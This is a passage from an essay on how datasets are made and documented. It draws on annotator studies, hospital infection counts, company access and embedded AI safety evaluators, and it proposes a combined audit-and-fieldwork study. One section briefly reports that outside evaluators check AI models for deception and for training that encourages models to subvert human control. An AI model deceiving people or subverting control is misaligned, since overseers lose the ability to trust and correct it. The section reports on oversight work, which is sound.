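Other annotators find work through online platforms, where a client may know them only from a profile. In *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) studied such workers in Bangladesh over eight months in 2024 and 2025. They interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom had done data annotation, and spent almost 60 hours observing classes at training centres in Dhaka and Jashore.

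Some of the workers dealt with clients under someone else's identity. One man worked through a friend in the United States, using the friend's computer remotely, as well as the friend's phone number and bank details. The friend "became the face of the profile", said the worker, who earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. Another had opened his account with his elder brother's identity card because he was under 18.

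Clients in turn concealed the workers. They pressured six people to sign non-disclosure agreements, offered nine extra money to remain anonymous, and threatened eight with legal action for including finished work in their portfolios.

One woman who transcribed recordings said she uploaded the audio privately to YouTube, downloaded the automatic captions, tidied them with another tool and sent them to the client. This cut the job from two or three hours to 20 or 30 minutes.

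A dataset's creators could therefore write in good faith that their annotators were American, or that people had transcribed every recording by hand, and be wrong. An auditor would still find the documentation complete. The mistake would be harmless for some users, since where annotators live doesn't affect how well they draw boxes around bicycles. But a researcher who wants to know which jokes Americans find offensive would be studying the opinions of people who aren't American. A company that tests speech recognition against the transcripts would partly be measuring how closely its system resembles YouTube's. Before testing, it should have someone check a sample of the transcripts against the recordings and compare any errors with those in YouTube's captions.

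How often this happens is unknown. Rahman and Sultana did not trace any of these practices to a particular dataset, and many of their participants mainly designed logos, built websites or did other work that has little to do with training data. The researchers watched lessons but not paid annotation, so the accounts of shortcuts and borrowed names come from interviews. Still, people have little reason to invent stories about breaking a platform's rules. The participants told these stories, under pseudonyms, to researchers who came from their country and spoke their language, and they are unlikely to have reported the same things on a client's form.

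### Infections that some hospitals did not count

A study of English hospitals shows what happens when many teams answer the same question about their data, which the studies above do not show because each concerns one project or a few workplaces. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units took part in Matching Michigan, a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. All the units received the same standard definitions and reported their infections to a central database. At the end, the adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use, almost the same as the 1.4 in the American project that the organisers were trying to match.

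In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report spending about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the Matching Michigan programme, and interviewing 98 members of staff. In *What counts?*, a short account of the part of the study about counting, Dixon-Woods (2013) writes that variation in how the units gathered and interpreted their data was "rife".

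Some of the variation in reported infections began with the definition, which had a strict and a looser version. Under the strict version, a laboratory had to find the same microbe in two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Many laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reported infections met only the looser version, which required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement about where the infection had started. Doctors differed in how readily they suspected an infection and in how many samples they sent for testing. A unit that tests less will tend to find fewer infections, regardless of how clean its lines are.

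Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out low-risk patients, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual cases, such as patients with several lines after a complex operation.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a unit has four infections in 2,000 line days. Low-risk patients account for 500 of those days and none of the infections, while complex cases account for 200 days and two infections.

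| Patients counted | Infections | Line days | Rate per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Everyone except low-risk patients | 4 | 1,500 | 2.7 |
| Everyone except complex cases | 2 | 1,800 | 1.1 |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, although the patients and their care are the same in all three rows.

The researchers considered whether staff were manipulating the figures to look good, but found that this played little or no part. Dixon-Woods calls most of the reasons the figures could not be fairly compared "mundane". This is awkward for both sides in the dispute about audits. Critics who worry about box-ticking tend to look for people who put the form before the work, but these figures came from honest people trying to follow a definition. Defenders cannot assume that a clearer definition would solve the problem, since these units already had detailed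 ones.

Given this finding, health officials should stop using the rates to rank or fine hospitals. *Lining Up* (2013), a report from the Health Foundation, the charity that funded the research, similarly urges caution about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. A unit can still follow its own rate over time if it keeps counting in the same way. In one of the 17 units, staff discovered that infections were far more common than they had realised, changed how they worked, and saw the rate fall to zero. In some others, staff took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, although their counting was too unreliable to support that.

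Box-ticking also occurred. A senior nurse described getting emails in which the hospital's management asked only why the figures were late: "So you go back to just tick boxing." The programme also promoted a checklist for inserting the lines. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should go through it during the procedure, when it could still remind a doctor to put on a mask. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, only two units consistently used it that way.

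The comparison with datasets is closest where documentation contains a number, since most fields in a datasheet are prose and nobody ranks teams by them. Suppose a conference asks what share of the images people checked by hand, and two teams both answer 20 per cent. The first team counted every image that a student scrolled past, while the second counted only those that two people examined separately. Two auditors would agree about both answers, and the second team would get no credit for its extra work.

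## How far fieldwork can reach, and how it can be joined to audits

Most fieldworkers who study datasets know only one project or two workplaces, unlike the researchers who visited English intensive care units. Auditors reasonably ask what anyone else can conclude from so few cases.

### Fourteen months for one dataset

Scoring a dataset with Bhardwaj and colleagues' rubric takes a reviewer about an hour, so two reviewers can each score the same 30 datasets in a combined 60 hours. Engdahl followed a single dataset for 14 months. No conference with 2,000 submissions could send an ethnographer to study each one, even if every team agreed to take part.

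Fieldwork takes less time if researchers visit a site instead of staying there. The observers in the English intensive care units spent about 910 hours in 19 units, or about 48 hours in each. That is still much more than an hour, but researchers don't have to repeat it for every dataset. Once an ethnographer has seen a labelling rule change in a group chat, auditors can ask hundreds of teams whether their rules changed too.

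One case can prove that something happens, and often how, but not how common it is. The café tables are enough to show that a team can complete a datasheet honestly and still release inconsistent labels, but the ethnographer who saw this can't tell whether one team in fifty does it or most do. Even a dozen published cases would be a poor guide to frequency, because fieldworkers go where people let them in and write about what surprised them.

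A different fieldworker might also have given a different account. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, argue that data workers bring their own backgrounds to the images they collect and label, and the same is surely true of the researchers who watch them. This matters more for interpreting events than for recording them. Anyone with access to the chat can confirm when the supervisor sent his message, but whether it shows his authority over the labellers is a matter of judgement. A second fieldworker who visits separately would be a useful check on that judgement, but would double the cost.

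People also behave differently when they are being watched. At a Toronto hospital, Srigley and colleagues (2014) put electronic counters on the hand-gel dispensers and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. A supervisor with an ethnographer in the room might well send his labellers back to the early photographs. Ethnographers reply that people get used to them over weeks or months, which is plausible but hard to verify. A better reply is that people who know they are being watched tend to take more care, so the bias mostly runs in one direction. The surgical teams in Levy and colleagues' study skipped most of the checklist with observers present, so their usual practice was probably no better. An observed lapse is therefore much stronger evidence of how a team usually works than a week without lapses. Messages the team wrote before the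 ethnographer arrived avoid the problem.

Pseudonyms are harder to defend. Engdahl doesn't name the video dataset he studied, so a developer who reads that it shows few bedrooms can't be sure whether it is the benchmark she uses. Another researcher can't ask "Jane" what she told the volunteers, either. An ethnographer could deposit her notes in an archive that lets approved researchers read them in confidence, as archives already do with sensitive survey data. Other scholars could then check her account, but the developer still wouldn't know which dataset it was about.

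### Getting through the door

None of these replies helps if the company refuses to let the researcher in. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that only AI companies hold the datasets they use to fine-tune their models, and that academic partnerships usually come with tight restrictions and need the company's approval.

*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) gives the fullest account of what it is like to do fieldwork on technology companies. Scheuerman studied them for five years, both as an outsider and on temporary contracts inside them. Three of the studies from outside involved 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation.

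For researchers outside the companies, the main difficulty was finding people who dared to talk. Calls for volunteers on social media failed, and recruiting for one study took about a year, mostly through personal introductions. Many employees worried about their non-disclosure agreements. One woman had left her company over ethical concerns and had never discussed it with anybody there. "The NDA is really the fear," she said. Others agreed to an interview, then withdrew when their company was in the news. Some wanted Scheuerman to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would have made them feel safer but would have made the results harder to publish.

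Working inside a company gave Scheuerman a company email address and more trust, but it also gave the company a say in the research. Scheuerman published one study with help from colleagues there, and the company later revoked access to the data. Another study, on how people in computer vision think about identity, remains unpublished because the company never gave permission. When a team wanted to measure content moderators' physical reactions to the material they reviewed, the company feared legal liability and leaks, so it approved interviews, surveys and card sorting instead.

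Annotators were the hardest people to reach. Scheuerman wanted to speak to the people who labelled a large technology company's data, but colleagues there asked its data teams and lawyers and learned that the annotators' contracts ruled it out. Scheuerman instead spoke to people at a smaller data-production company and to freelancers, who could describe their work but not name their clients. Speaking to them is a sensible way to learn how annotation tends to go, but it cannot explain the labels in any particular company's dataset.

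Other researchers report similar trouble getting access. For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), researchers asked two large multinationals for interviews, and both refused after assessing the risk. For *Going public* (2023), a study of how commercial AI labs involve the public, researchers sent 47 personal invitations and recruited only a small group, many of whom were already interested in ethics. Companies do sometimes agree. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners since 2019, though these include surveys and interviews as well as fieldwork.

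Researchers can gain access to a company by taking a job there. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) draws on about six months in 2017 when its first author worked as a data scientist at a company and led two of its projects. The company had agreed to the research. The researchers could describe how people there argued over data, but a non-disclosure agreement barred them from copying any datasets or proprietary code, so outsiders cannot check the files to see who was right.

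### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders gained unusually deep access to two leading AI companies for a purpose other than ethnography. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise during its development. Ethnographers make a similar objection to studying a dataset only through its finished documentation.

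Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a place to work, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

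A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The visits are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months for a team of six. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot falls short of that according to both NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

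These arrangements concern model safety, and their stated aims do not include finding out how either company curates its training data. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, which might lead it to some of the training material, but it has not set out to learn who labelled that material or what the company threw away. The pledge behind METR's access at Anthropic is broader. It covers "training pipelines and processes", which could include data, in the words of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. But Anthropic also gives "compute or training information" as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly, so an evaluator who learned how the company filters its data might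 have to leave that out of the report.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check, because its staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. An ethnographer in a company would be in the same position, and would also be tempted to write kindly about people she hoped to visit again. A contract can't fully remove that temptation, but ethnographers should negotiate the right Apollo Research has to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then at least learn what the ethnographer wasn't allowed to see.

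### When the builders study themselves

Researchers who build their own dataset don't need anyone's permission to observe how it is made. World Wide Dishes, a dataset for testing how well AI systems depict the world's food, contains 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) presents the dataset. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), written by largely the same people, describes what it took to make it.

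Magomere and colleagues write that all participants "gave informed consent", which would satisfy most auditors. Hall and colleagues report that the project's first consent form failed. The project relied on "community ambassadors", volunteers who recruited contributors in their home regions and helped them take part. During testing, the ambassadors warned that people could read the form in their own language but not understand it, partly because of terms such as "cookies". The organisers wrote a short version and linked to the full one. The statement about consent may be true, but a team planning a similar project would learn far more from reading why the organisers revised the form.

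Contributors kept uploading photographs from the web, although the instructions were to use their own pictures or openly licensed ones. The ambassadors held teaching sessions, and the organisers deleted every image whose licence they couldn't verify and searched for replacements. Of the 372 images in the dataset, only 71 are contributors' own uploads. A developer who wants to know what these dishes look like in home kitchens should therefore be careful with the rest.

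Some of the written entries draw on more than one person's knowledge, because contributors phoned their mothers and grandmothers to ask about recipes and utensils. But a ranking on the project's website, reproduced by Hall and colleagues, credits 33 Philippine dishes to only one contributor and 85 Algerian dishes to only four.

Hall and colleagues based their account on project documents and on reflections that nine organisers wrote or recorded some months after the collection ended. A researcher with ethnographic experience, who had not helped to build the dataset, joined to set the questions, which was a good precaution. The main finding, that the ambassadors' work made the project possible, is probably right, but all nine organisers had an obvious interest in it because they had also been ambassadors. The account covers the contributors mostly through the ambassadors' summaries of what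 contributors had told them. To their credit, the organisers report their own unease about asking friends and relatives to work unpaid.

An outsider can also join a team partway. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) reports on eight months with Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse. Tattle works remotely, so the fieldwork took place mostly in chat channels and online meetings, along with 12 interviews. In one project, 23 contributors, including social workers and journalists, met in six workshops to write Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models. The first author helped to define the kinds of harm the prompts should cover, and worked with Tattle on principles for paying contributors and governing the data. Tattle wanted to pay people as experts, but had no agreed standard for what that meant beyond a minimum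 or living wage, and it was unclear what rights contributors should keep over what they had written. A researcher who takes part in the work hears such arguments as they happen, but may later be describing a decision she helped to make.

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, worked with activists and journalists to label news reports about violence against women. They wanted to respect everyone's knowledge of local context, but found they had to limit how much context counted and settle for what they call a "tactical consensus" on the labels. A user who saw only the agreed labels would not know how much discussion went into them.

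### Who decides what to write down

In all these projects, the researchers decided what to report. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a part in that decision. Miceli and colleagues had found in their earlier fieldwork that annotators deferred to clients whose purposes they often didn't know. For the 2022 study, the team worked with firms in Argentina and Bulgaria over two and a half years, conducting 33 interviews and five design workshops and testing documentation prototypes with their intended users.

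They concluded that documentation should describe both how people produce the data and what the finished dataset contains, and that it should serve the workers as well as the client. In the street-photograph project, the labellers might keep a shared page with the current rules, the date of each change and a space for questions. The labeller who asked about café tables could post the question there, and the answer would still be on the page after the chat had moved on, where an auditor could read it later.

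The study shows what workers and firms need from such documents, but not whether the documents lead to better data. Workers also won't write down everything they think. An annotator who finds the client's categories foolish, for example, may not want to say so in a document the client can read.

In *Science Friction* (2011), Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues drew on ethnographic studies of large environmental science projects to distinguish metadata as a product from metadata as a process. The product is the lasting description attached to the data. The process is the communication through which people make sense of the data, such as an email about what a column means or a conversation about a faulty sensor. They found that these exchanges were often incomplete, improvised and very useful, and concluded that metadata products usually need such exchanges to supplement them.

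Suppose a developer in another country emails the street-photograph team to ask whether a parked scooter counts as an obstruction. The datasheet doesn't mention scooters, but a student replies the same afternoon. For her, the documentation has worked, though the team would get no credit for the reply under a rubric. In eight months the student will leave and the address will stop working, but the datasheet will still be as useful as it was. Metadata as a process depends on people staying around, which is a serious weakness for a dataset that others may use for ten years.

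Auditors could measure a small part of this process with little effort by sending every team the same kind of question a user might ask, then recording whether the team replies and whether the answer helps. Teams could also publish the questions and answers so that other users can find them without writing in.

### Thirty datasets and six teams

Taylor and colleagues combined an audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor with a trace ethnography, and they encourage other researchers to combine the two methods. Researchers would have to do this for a whole group of datasets, and also inspect the data, to settle the dispute about documentation scores.

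The researchers could start with 30 similar datasets, such as collections of photographs sorted into categories, whose teams are working on a new version. The datasets should be similar because a 5 per cent error rate for pictures of buses is not comparable to the same rate for hate speech. The study would have four parts.

1. Two auditors score the documentation of each dataset with the rubric, and record their scores before discussing them.
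2. Inspectors who haven't seen the scores relabel 200 random records from each dataset. They also check the licence and any claim that they can count.
3. The organisers divide the datasets into high, middle and low scorers and draw two from each group. Fieldworkers, who don't know the scores either, spend about 50 hours with each of these six teams as it works on the new version, and interview its members about the old one. Where a team refuses observation, they rely on interviews and project records, and report the refusal.
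4. Experienced curators judge how well each team curated its data, without seeing its name or its score. One panel rates all 30 datasets from the inspectors' reports, and another rates the six from the fieldworkers' reports.

The cost would be manageable:

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 30 datasets × 2 auditors × 1 hour | 60 |
| Inspection | 30 datasets × 200 records × 2 inspectors × 3 minutes | 600 |
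| Fieldwork | 6 teams × 50 hours | 300 |
| Judging | 36 reports × 3 judges × 1 hour | 108 |
| Total | | 1,068 |

That is between six and seven months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time needed to negotiate access and write up field notes. Inspection takes more time than fieldwork here because it covers every dataset.

Each side in the dispute should expect different results:

| Result | What it would favour |
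|---|---|
| Datasets with high scores have fewer errors and better ratings, and the fieldwork reports do not change the picture | Auditing the documents |
| Scores have little to do with errors or ratings, and fieldworkers see teams writing text to satisfy a form | Distrusting the audits |
| Scores and inspection agree, but judges who read the fieldwork reports rate the six teams very differently because of decisions that left no mark on the documents or files | Studying the curators |
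| Inspection agrees with the fieldwork ratings, but the scores do not | Opening the files |

Thirty datasets would be enough to detect a strong relationship but not to measure it well. If the researchers found a correlation of 0.5 between scores and ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. They could then conclude that the scores had some value, but not whether they were a rough guide or a good one.

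A good correlation also would not fully address the critics' argument that scores stop tracking quality once people are rewarded for them, because these 30 teams may never have seen the rubric. The researchers should give the rubric to half of the teams, chosen at random, and promise to publish those teams' scores for the new version of their datasets. Then they would score and inspect the new versions from all 30 teams. If scores rose in the group with the rubric but its error rate was no better than the other group's, the teams would mostly have improved their text. If the errors fell too, having to document the work would have changed how the teams did it. The researchers should split each pair of teams chosen for fieldwork between the two groups, in case the visits make people more careful. With 15 teams in each group, only a large effect would show up.

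The six field visits could expose a failure that everything else had missed. Suppose two of the six teams change a labelling rule halfway and never recheck the earlier records, and one of the two has a top score. This would prove that a high score does not rule out the problem, but it would reveal very little about how common the problem is. Even if the six were a random sample of all teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency would run from about 4 to 78 per cent. Finding no cases among the six would also be only weak evidence that the failure is rare, since a failure that occurs in one team out of ten will be absent from six random teams more than half the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). To estimate the rate, the researchers would have to take what they had learned from those two teams back to a much larger sample, ask every team when its rules changed, and compare the answers with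 the dates on the labels.
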